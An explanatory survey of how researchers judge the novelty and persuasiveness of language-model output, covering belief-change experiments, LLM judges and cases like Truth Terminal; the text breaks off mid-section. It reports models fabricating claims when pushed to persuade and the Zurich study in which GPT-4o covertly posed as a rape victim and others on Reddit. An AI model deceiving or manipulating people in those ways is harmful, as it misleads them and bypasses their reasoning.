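# Novel, persuasive and reality-bending ideas from language models, and how they are evaluated

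## What counts as a novel, a persuasive or a reality-bending idea

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text on request. People use them to draft letters and code, argue about politics, write fiction and speculate about consciousness or God, and some readers have taken up the results as philosophy, myth or religion. Researchers want to know whether such output is new, whether it persuades anyone, and whether it can change how a person interprets the world. Most of their vocabulary comes from philosophers and psychologists, who were studying novelty and persuasion long before chatbots existed.

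### Novelty and creativity

Novelty is how much something differs from what already exists. People can judge that difference, or a program can compute it against a body of text. Novelty alone doesn't make something valuable, since ten seconds of random typing will almost certainly produce text that is new and worthless. Psychologists therefore usually reserve the word "creativity" for what is both new and valuable, where "valuable" can mean useful, effective or fit for the task. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), psychologists accept this definition so widely that it is called "the standard definition".

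Philosophers are less content with a definition of creativity that requires value. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to torture them. They argue that the device is no good for anything, even torture, but may still be creative. Berys Gaut keeps value in the definition but asks only that a thing be good of its kind. Gaut's version is more useful for judging text, because we can judge a proof as a proof and a swindle as a swindle without having to approve of the swindle.

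An idea can be new to the person who has it without being new in history. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the philosopher Margaret Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden calls the girl's idea "psychologically" creative because it is new to her, but not "historically" creative, because Shakespeare had it before her. It is hard to establish that an idea is new to a language model in even the first sense, because developers train these models on something close to the whole of the web, and a model has very probably been trained on *Macbeth*.

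Boden also sorts creativity by how the new idea comes about:

- **Combination** joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Niels Bohr compared the atom to the solar system.
- **Exploration** stays inside an existing style of thinking (Boden's term is a "conceptual space") and finds something that its rules allowed all along. Dickens called Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner", and English grammar had always permitted that many adjectives before a noun.
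- **Transformation** changes the rules of the domain. Lobachevsky and other mathematicians dropped one of Euclid's axioms and arrived at geometries that Euclid's system had made impossible.

She compares exploration to turning off the motorway on to a lane that was already on the map, and transformation to re-routing the motorway.

Some philosophers add a further condition, that only an agent can create anything. On this view, a snowflake may be new and beautiful without being creative. Whether a language model is an agent in the relevant sense is disputed. Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, deal with this dispute by separating the observable qualities of a product from the process and the person behind it. Tests of novelty examine the product, so a high score doesn't show whether the model is an agent.

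### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is an intentional attempt to change someone's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour through communication. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) uses nearly this wording and counts both rational persuasion and manipulation as persuasion. Rational persuasion openly engages a person's reasoning with arguments and evidence, while manipulation covertly exploits or bypasses that reasoning, for example by deception (inducing false beliefs). *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) adds that the target must be able, at least in principle, to resist, which excludes threats and force.

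"Intentional" is an awkward word to apply to software. Jones and Bergen note that a model could come to write persuasively because its training text contained persuasion, because training rewarded persuasive output, or because a user's instructions called for it. None of these settles whether the model intends anything. Experimenters mostly avoid the problem by telling the model which side to argue, so that at least a human intends the attempt to persuade.

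Rational persuasion is easier to distinguish from manipulation in theory than in a conversation. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, describe a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. Selection of facts is another grey area, since every statement in a one-sided case can be true. A surgeon can also truthfully describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, but some evidence suggests that more patients will agree to it when they hear the survival rate.

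That last case comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which also describes competing definitions of manipulation. Some philosophers define it as influence that bypasses reason, others as trickery, others as pressure, and a minority doubt that any single definition works. Jones and Bergen rely on covertness, which fits deception and framing well but fits guilt trips and nagging poorly, because the target of a guilt trip usually notices it. A researcher who counts manipulative passages in a transcript has to take a position on what counts as manipulation, even if the published paper doesn't mention it.

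The distinction also doesn't separate harmful persuasion from harmless persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

### Ideas that change how a person reads many facts

"Reality-bending" has no agreed definition or standard test. A working definition is an idea, whether true or delusional, that changes how a person interprets many facts at once. Someone who comes to accept natural selection, for example, will look differently at fossils, pigeon breeds, island birds and the human appendix. Someone who becomes convinced that all their colleagues are informers will find new meaning in every greeting and closed door. Learning that a mountain is thirty metres taller than the old maps showed doesn't qualify, because it changes only one belief.

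Boden's transformation is the closest established concept to a reality-bending idea, but transformation concerns what somebody working in a domain is able to think up, and the result has to be new. A reality-bending idea only has to be new to the reader, so it can be thousands of years old. For example, a teenager might hear for the first time that free will could be an illusion. The effect of such an idea is also hard to measure, because a questionnaire about one belief will only show a change in that belief, even if the person has revised all the beliefs connected to it.

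An idea can be novel, persuasive or seemingly deep without being the other two. Imagine three sheets of paper on a village noticeboard. The first is an accurate leaflet about flu vaccination. It repeats what doctors have said for years, but forty people book an appointment because of it. The second is a correct proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before. It changes no one's mind, because no one in the village can follow it. The third reads: "We are the silence in which the universe hears itself." People nod at it, although the sentiment is stock and too vague to be true. It may not change anyone's beliefs, but people asked to rate the three sheets for depth might well put it first.

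A test that rewards the leaflet measures persuasion, and the theorem would fail it. If a panel gives its highest marks to the last sheet, it is measuring how profound a sentence sounds.

### Where a model's text comes from

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary that might come next. A sampling procedure picks one of them, adds it to the text, and the computation runs again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

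P(x₁ … x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁ … x_T₋₁)

Here x₁ is the first token, x_T is the last, and the bar means "given". After the words "Her grief was a", the token "weight" might have a probability of 20%, "wave" 15% and "stapler" one in a million. The model samples from these probabilities rather than always picking the likeliest token, so the same prompt can yield different stories. Raising a setting called temperature flattens the probabilities, so "stapler" turns up more often. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) cites earlier work by Peeperkorn and colleagues in which higher temperature was only weakly related to judged novelty and more strongly related to incoherence.

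Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that an AI agent (a language model running in a loop, with access to tools) can be creative by combining and exploring, but cannot transform a domain, because it draws each step from a statistical model of existing human language. This inference is weaker than it looks, because a text made entirely of fairly probable steps can still be one that nobody has written. To support their conclusion, they would have to show that no such text ever breaks a rule of its domain. They grant that testing for transformational creativity is an open and perhaps unsolvable problem.

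Training a model to predict web text produces a base model, which continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Further training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people pick the better of two answers, and training then makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. Some developers do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward is a score that approximates the raters' choices. Others use direct preference optimisation, which trains the model directly on the ranked pairs.

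Preference training therefore teaches a model to produce what raters prefer, and raters may not prefer the unfamiliar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises work by Zhang and colleagues in which raters tended to favour the responses that a base model considered more likely, even when the answers were matched for correctness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two other common errors in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and raters sometimes prefer a fluent wrong answer. Raters compare two texts, probably quickly, and the familiar one is easier to take in, so they may choose it even if they have nothing against originality.

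The training can also exaggerate a mild preference. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that the standard methods heavily over-represent the majority's choice, and gives the example of two synonyms that people like almost equally. To take invented numbers, suppose a model uses "begin" and "start" equally often, and 60 raters in 100 prefer "begin". A penalty with weight β keeps the trained model close to its starting point. If the reward reproduces the raters' split exactly, the best policy under that penalty picks "begin" with odds of (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). With β at 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The raters' 60–40 split becomes about 98–2 in the output, and an unusual phrase that 40% of readers would have preferred could almost disappear in the same way.

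It is unclear, however, how much preference training is to blame. Nik Khah and Bahreini generated short stories with two small open model families at every stage from base model to finished assistant, then measured how improbable each token was according to a model from the other family. The stories became more predictable by about 9% per token in one family and 25% in the other, and almost all of that change came with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu that found the opposite pattern, in which variety survived supervised fine-tuning and fell during preference training. The studies measured different things (how predictable a text is, and how much a model's answers vary), so both may be right about their own models. Raters' taste for the familiar is a plausible cause of conventional writing, but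 imitation of conventional example answers could account for much of it on its own.

### What counts as evidence

Ratings by people are the most direct evidence about novelty and quality. Readers might score a text for originality or choose the better of two texts. Because readers are slow and expensive, researchers often substitute an LLM judge, a language model that scores or ranks the output of other models. These judges tend to favour longer answers or whichever answer comes first, and the wording of the question can make their judgements useless. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked LLM judges to compare a story with a copy whose words were in random order. One judge chose the scrambled version 87% of the time when asked which text was "more creative", but preferred the original when asked which was better. The judge was a small model, and larger ones may well do better, but its answers about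 creativity did not measure what the experimenters intended.

A program can score a story without a human reader by calculating how improbable the story is under a given language model, as described above, or how far it is from a collection of earlier texts. These scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but they measure difference from other text, so scrambled words can also score high.

The usual evidence of persuasion is a measured change in belief or behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) is a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. People rated a belief from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for at least five exchanges, and rated it again. A control group read information cards instead. Belief change is the difference between the two groups' shifts. If the chatbot group moves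 12 points and the control group 5, the conversation accounts for 7. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to slanted reading. Participants then had the chance to act on their final view, in one task by committing money. These measures don't show whether a belief changed because of a guilt trip or a good argument.

A simulated persuadee is a language model that plays the person to be persuaded and reports its "belief" before and after. Researchers can use it for tests that would be unethical on people, such as trying to talk someone into a fraud, but the results are only as accurate as the simulation. Dementaviciute and colleagues add that automated scores mix a model's ability to persuade with its willingness to try, because a model that refuses to attempt a swindle scores zero, just like one that tries and fails.

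Researchers and commentators interpret this evidence in three ways. The first view is that models persuade by supplying information. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports experiments in which models that included more facts in their answers persuaded people more. The second view is that models can originate whole belief systems, which people then adopt and pass on. The third view, which opposes the other two, is that model output is fluent but conventional, and mostly resembles what people and other models have already written.

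## The view that models persuade by supplying information

On this view, a language model can change someone's mind without a new idea, by drawing on a large stock of relevant facts and writing them out faster than a person can. The view holds that models now out-persuade human experts in written conversation, and that they do so because they supply more information. The evidence for the first claim is stronger than the evidence for the second.

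Most of that evidence comes from online experiments that measure belief change against a control group, which chats about something neutral or has no conversation. A computer assigns people to the groups at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike, and researchers can attribute the difference in belief change to the conversation with the persuader.

A shift of ten points on a 100-point scale would take someone from 40, mildly opposed, to 50, undecided. The figure is an average, so it could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that one person in five moved fifty and nobody else moved. Someone who goes from 20 to 30 still opposes the policy, so the figure doesn't predict votes.

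### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with the best human persuaders the researchers could find. With support from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, they ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, which produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, filing their plans before collecting any data.

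Some of the human persuaders were members of the public, and others had won a four-round online persuasion tournament. The researchers also recruited debaters from the world championships and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and competed for £1,000 bonuses. The canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations, earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week in advance.

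The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. In the first three experiments, models and humans tried to persuade people on ten British policy questions, in conversations of two to ten turns that typically took 14 minutes. Nobody told the people being persuaded whether their partner was human, but many probably guessed, since the models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second.

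Across the first two experiments, the models moved people 13.9 points further than a neutral conversation did, and the debaters moved them 6.0 points less than the models did. In the third experiment, canvassers moved people 6.9 points, which was 5.9 points less than the models did. The researchers also estimated an effect for each debater and member of the public, and none exceeded the models' average.

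In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap by giving debaters a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The researchers also slowed some of the models to a debater's pace and shortened their messages to the length of a debater's.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind the unrestricted models |
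|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted models | 294 | under 1 | – |
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted models | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |

Holding a model to 51 words (the researchers' target) turned out to be awkward, because models follow instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore reset the instruction every day with a formula:

target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

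Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. Long messages early on led to shorter ones later. For example, if a model had averaged 60 words by the halfway point, its new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words.

Coached debaters and restricted models did equally well, so speed and length must account for much of the models' advantage, though perhaps not all of it. Debaters without coaching wrote about as much as the restricted models, at about the same pace, but finished 6.0 points behind the unrestricted models, compared with 4.2 for the restricted ones. This difference is small and comes from comparing two experiments, so it could be noise, but the models may also have made better use of the same 55 words.

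The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. People talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children from 22,583 donors. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p. However, AppcoUK had raised about £36.50 per donor, and asking people for that much of their own money is different from asking for part of a bonus they have just received. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, makes the same objection and argues that the paper overstates its donation result.

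Most of the effect on opinions also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their views again. Among them, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift. Earlier follow-ups had found that a larger share of the effect remained, but they took place only one month after political conversations and two months after conversations about conspiracy theories.

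Hackenburg and colleagues narrowed their conclusion between versions. In the June text, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), they called AI more capable than "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit". In the November revision, they limit the claim to text-based conversation and the experts they tested. The narrower wording is better because the chat software stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, restrictions that a campaigner with a phone wouldn't face. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade, so the experiments can't show how a model would compare with a friend or a family doctor.

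Earlier studies had found models and humans about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants in total. It found a Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, of 0.02 in the models' favour. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.048 to 0.093, so the data can't distinguish the difference from zero.

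Progress in the models probably explains some of the change from matching human persuaders to beating them, but the newer experiments also changed the format. The meta-analysis, which ended its search in May 2025, covered systems from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and seven of its twelve comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. Hölbling and colleagues found that model, format and topic together explained 82% of the variation between results, but they fitted that analysis to only twelve data points and warn that it may be fitting noise.

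Studies disagree on whether the format matters. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. The second study, published in *Science* in December 2025, covered 76,977 British participants, 19 models and 707 political issues, so it deserves more weight on this point, at least for British politics.

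Conversations with models have also persuaded people more than a campaign advert did. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two experiments with 19,145 people. Conversations with models raised the share who thought illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The video lasted under a minute and the typical conversation contained over 600 words from the chatbot, so people had far more exposure to the model's side of the argument, and it is hard to say which is more persuasive per minute.

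### Whether information is the cause

The 2025 study in *Science* gives the best overview of what makes a model more persuasive, because it varied several factors at once. The table shows each effect in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| A newer release of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.50 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
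| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

Larger models tend to be more persuasive, but the effect of size is modest. The two releases of GPT-4o were probably about the same size and differed in their post-training (what the developer does to a model after it has learned to predict text). The gap in persuasiveness between them was larger than the 3.19 points that the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the researchers found no reliable relationship between size and persuasiveness.

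With the reply-choosing method, someone could build a persuasive system cheaply. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and the predictor picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with or ahead of the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them almost no more persuasive.

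Personalisation had very little effect here, although people have worried about it for years. The researchers gave the model a participant's stated reasons and first rating, and they also trained models on data that included age, gender and party, but each method added less than one point.

The most important evidence for the information view is the effect of the instruction to supply facts, because the researchers assigned instructions at random. Each model received one of eight instructions, including to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, to practise "deep canvassing" (long, sympathetic conversation about personal experience), or just to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to provide facts and evidence did best, at 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for "be as persuasive as you can". Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the instruction just to be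 persuasive.

The researchers then counted every statement that a fact-checker could check. Models were more persuasive under instructions that produced more of these claims, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The average correlation was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99, so we can be fairly confident that the correlation is positive but much less sure how strong it is.

The 2026 contest with experts showed the same pattern. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and restricted ones made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between humans and models was too small to detect. This suggests that a human who made as many claims as a model would be about as persuasive, though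 a person probably couldn't type 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked rival explanations. Poor strategy does not seem to explain why the humans lost, because the 71% of human conversations that relied more on stories, open questions or the listener's values than on facts were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. Sounding more confident does not seem to explain the models' lead either. They used fewer emphatic words than the humans, though also fewer hedges, and adjusting for both left their lead intact. When the researchers slowed the models and shortened their messages, people's ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points each, while ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment each fell by between 6 and 7 points.

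None of this evidence quite isolates the effect of information. Slowing a model down changes its speed, the length of its messages and the number of claims it makes together, and no one randomly assigned the number of claims. A cleaner test would remove the facts and keep the rest of the model's behavior the same.

The election experiments that *Nature* published in December 2025 came close to that test. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the American, Canadian or Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. In the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey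 and Torres, 2025). Shifts in Canada and Poland reached about 10 points.

Bots told not to use facts were far less persuasive, according to an AFP report carried by Vanguard. David Rand, a senior author on both the *Nature* and *Science* papers, told AFP that this contradicts a common belief in political psychology that people ignore facts that conflict with their party loyalties. Participants knew in advance that they would be talking to an AI, so the effect didn't depend on mistaking it for a person. But the ban on facts might have made the bots awkward or evasive, which would also have made them less persuasive.

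Chen and colleagues' results are the most troublesome for the information view. They gave four models the instruction to supply facts that had worked best in the *Science* study, and on average it did no better than a plain request to persuade. With GPT-4.1 it did much worse, and the shift in support fell from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. The other three models improved slightly, well within the margin of error. The results were still uneven overall when the study added newer models, with the instruction making Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less so. Telling a model to supply facts is only an indirect way of supplying them, so this doesn't refute the claim that information persuades. But it does show that the 27% gain in the *Science* study doesn't hold for every model.

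Information that changes people's opinions may not also change their behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. So in the donation experiment, they told Claude to concentrate on facts about what a donation would achieve. The kind of fact probably matters as well as the quantity, at least when the aim is to get someone to act.

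Even if the number of claims does cause persuasion, it isn't obvious that people are responding to what the claims say. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations that their data can't separate:

- Each extra claim adds a little weight to the case.
- A longer list is more likely to include the one argument that this particular listener cares about.
- People take a long list as a sign that the case must be strong, without weighing the items on it.

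Only the first two explanations count as persuasion by information. If the third is right, the model persuades by appearing well informed, and thirty weak claims might persuade nearly as well as thirty good ones. An experiment that held the number of claims fixed and varied their relevance could help settle whether it is right.

None of these explanations requires the model to have original ideas. The fact-checking gives some support for this. In both Hackenburg studies, an automated system checked claims by searching the web, so the claims it found accurate must mostly have been published already, even if they were new to the listener. The experiments can't show whether an original argument would have worked better, because no one scored the claims for novelty or told the models to look for new ones.

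### False claims persuade about as well as true ones

The researchers counted false claims as information too. In the *Science* study, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, and the techniques that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The newer GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to supply facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 dropped from 70% to 56% in one of the experiments.

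Lies do not seem to be especially persuasive. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. The more likely explanation for the link between persuasion and false claims is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs short of true ones and starts to make them up, and the listener can't tell the difference.

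In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.05) to whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot.

In the election experiments, models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more false claims, which Rand attributes to less accurate right-leaning material in the training data. They did so even when explicitly told to be truthful, according to a commentary that Nature Asia (2025) quotes. So a model that persuades by supplying information isn't necessarily persuading people rationally, and may deceive them without being told to.

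### Whether the effect survives outside experiments

If models are this persuasive, their influence should be visible somewhere. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for it after the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts but admitted that they hadn't been very effective. Republicans did about 90% of that spending and lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if the adverts had changed minds, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

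This argument is weaker than it looks. The experiments found that conversations with a model were persuasive, but an advert can't respond to the viewer, even if it was made with AI. Using AI to make a video mostly reduces its cost. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the adverts, and a party may well spend more because it expects to lose. The polls don't settle the matter, because a poll taken after an advert has aired already includes its effect, and pollsters can also miss by four points because they reached the wrong people or misjudged who would turn out.

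Tadepalli has better evidence from campaigns in which chatbots texted voters, since these were conversations. In one campaign, only 1.7% of the targeted voters responded. Between 10% and 20% of those who did kept texting for an hour or more, far longer than any conversation in the experiments.

By a rough calculation, such a campaign could change few votes even if the chatbot were as persuasive as the experiments suggest. Out of 100,000 targeted voters, 1,700 would respond. In the American election experiment, about one participant in 25 changed their stated vote. If the same share of responders did so, the campaign would gain 68 votes, or less than 0.1 per cent of its targets, which is too few for a poll to detect. Election totals would look much the same if the chatbots were useless as they would if the chatbots were very persuasive but hardly anyone talked to them.

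Tadepalli's second body of evidence is about covert propaganda. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. In the first report, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale for how far a campaign spreads, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Again, these operations failed to find an audience. They also used older models than the ones that beat the debaters, and the reports cover only operations that OpenAI caught.

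The midterms support Tadepalli's explanation of the gap, which is that experiments remove the hardest part of persuasion, getting people's attention. They don't show that the experiments were wrong about what happens once a person is listening. Participants have agreed to give a stranger their attention for a quarter of an hour, and Tadepalli suspects that people who volunteer for this don't hold their views firmly. Voters at home can ignore the message. Simon also regards attention as the main obstacle, and cites an estimate that model-led persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional methods. The model-led figure includes the cost of reaching people, which is presumably why the saving is so modest even though a model can write for almost nothing.

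Tadepalli adds that participants treat the model as a trustworthy source by default, which probably does help it persuade them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT had three exchanges to persuade people of the consensus among economists. It persuaded them less when they perceived it as politically biased. An opponent who can convince voters that a chatbot is partisan may therefore make it less persuasive, even among voters who do talk to it.

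The effect also fades. Going by the 2026 follow-up, a voter whom a model persuaded in January would still have about two points of the shift in November. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would renew the effect. This may be the most important gap in this research, because many people now choose to talk to a chatbot every day.

Linch had already reached a sceptical conclusion before the midterms, in an October 2026 piece for the research organisation Forethought. Linch places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional in persuasive ability. This estimate covers much more than the experiment in which models beat professionals outright, including building relationships, capturing attention, shaping the views of a whole public and devising new ideologies or religions. A model could easily be the best in the world at a 14-minute written argument about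 policy but mediocre at keeping someone's trust for a year.

Linch openly gives more weight to an overall impression of real-world effects than to the experiments. That impression has the same problem as the midterm results. Persuasion that reaches few people has few visible effects, so a lack of visible effects is evidence about how far AI persuasion reaches but only weak evidence about ability. Linch's range is plausible as an estimate of what AI persuasion currently achieves in the world, but it's probably too low as a measure of what a model can do with a willing listener.

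### Two tests on ChangeMyView

Attention is not a problem in one setting outside the laboratory, the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite strangers to change their minds. Two groups have used the forum to test models, and Linch compares their results.

In a milder test, OpenAI had models write arguments in the style of the forum and paid contractors to rate them beside human replies. GPT-4o's arguments rated higher than roughly 78% of the human ones. No one on the forum took part. The contractors judged how persuasive each argument was, which doesn't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

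Researchers at the University of Zurich ran anonymous accounts on the forum itself, using GPT-4o to reply to real users without their knowledge or consent. By Linch's account, the model reached the 98th percentile of human users at changing people's minds. It also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

This was a serious ethical failure. The people in these arguments had agreed to debate strangers, but not to take part in an experiment, and certainly not to confide in a fictional rape victim. The researchers dropped the study after a public backlash and never published it as a finished paper, so the 98th percentile result has not been peer reviewed.

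The two percentiles also measure different things. One comes from contractors' ratings and the other from the reactions of people who had posted their own opinions, and the two comparisons used human replies from different groups. The gap of 20 percentile points between them therefore doesn't show how much laboratory tests underestimate a model. Linch still finds the Zurich test more realistic because it was unfair, arguing that anyone who uses AI to manipulate people will also lie.

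The false identities pose a problem for the information view. A person who says they survived an assault is asking readers to believe them because of who they are, which a fact-checker can't verify. The Zurich accounts combined invented life stories with ordinary arguments, so we can't tell from the result which of them changed people's minds. If the life stories accounted for much of the effect, then models have an effective means of persuasion that the experiments on policy questions barely tested, because those experiments mostly compared a model that supplied many facts with one that supplied fewer.

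## The view that models can originate belief systems that spread

The persuasion experiments gave a model a position to defend and measured how much one belief changed. People who think that models can originate belief systems argue that this overlooks a more important kind of influence. Marx and Freud mattered because they supplied terms such as "class struggle" and "the unconscious" that readers used to reinterpret wages, dreams and their own marriages, not because they shifted readers ten points on a policy question. On this view, we should test whether a model can produce a myth, a vocabulary or a framework that people or other models adopt and pass on. Linch's broad definition of persuasive ability includes devising ideologies and religions, but none of the experiments on policy questions or donations tested that ability.

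Those experiments could also miss such an ability because they report averages. If a doctrine moved one reader in 1,000 by 80 points and had no effect on the others, the average shift would be 0.08 points, far too small to detect. The same doctrine would win 100,000 followers among 100 million chatbot users.

The best-known evidence comes from four cases between 2024 and 2026. In each, a model produced text that people took an interest in, but it is much harder to tell how much of the result came from the model.

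### Infinite Backrooms and Truth Terminal

In early 2024, Andy Ayrey, who runs a research lab called Upward Spiral, began holding long conversations with Claude Opus, then a new Anthropic model. Blake Dodge tells the story in the online magazine Pirate Wires, largely from Ayrey's own account. Ayrey steered the model towards sex, consciousness and oblivion, then automated the process by having two models talk to each other. He prompted one with material about self-awareness and the other to simulate a computer, which moved that model away from its usual manner as an assistant. He stored the transcripts on a website, Infinite Backrooms.

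Ayrey estimates that about a third of the 9,000 conversations drifted towards ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one of them, the models wrote scripture for a mock religion based on "goatse", an obscene photograph that pranksters passed around in the early days of the web. According to the "Goatse Gospels", anyone who contemplates the image sees God and themselves, because the sacred and the profane are the same. Mystics have equated the two for centuries, but applying the idea to this photograph was probably new and is a good example of what Boden calls combination.

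Ayrey then trained another model on his own conversations with Claude. He wanted a copy of himself, but a coding error filled the training data with exchanges in which Claude had refused his requests. The resulting model, known as Truth Terminal, was crude, attention-seeking and fixated on the gospels. In July 2024, he gave it an account on X, which gained 8,000 followers in a week. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. When the account kept posting about "Goatseus Maximus", a stranger launched a cryptocurrency based on the idea. Truth Terminal endorsed the coin, and its market value reached $1.3 billion.

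Neither the coin's market value nor Andreessen's involvement shows how many people adopted any part of the gospels as a way of interpreting the world. The market value is the coin's latest price multiplied by the number of coins, and people will buy a coin if they expect someone else to pay more for it later. Andreessen may simply have found the account funny.

People also did much of the work. Ayrey chose the topics, wrote prompts, picked one conversation out of thousands, selected the training data (though poorly), opened the account and later filtered what it dealt with. He argues that if most new ideas recombine old ones, nothing has a greater capacity for new ideas than a language model. He may be right about the quantity, but a person had to notice which transcript contained a catchy religion. The case is therefore better evidence that models can produce many ideas than that they can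 recognize the good ones.

### Spiral personas

In the spring of 2025, some Reddit users announced that their chatbot had woken up. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) describes what happened next, based on a manual search of hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit.

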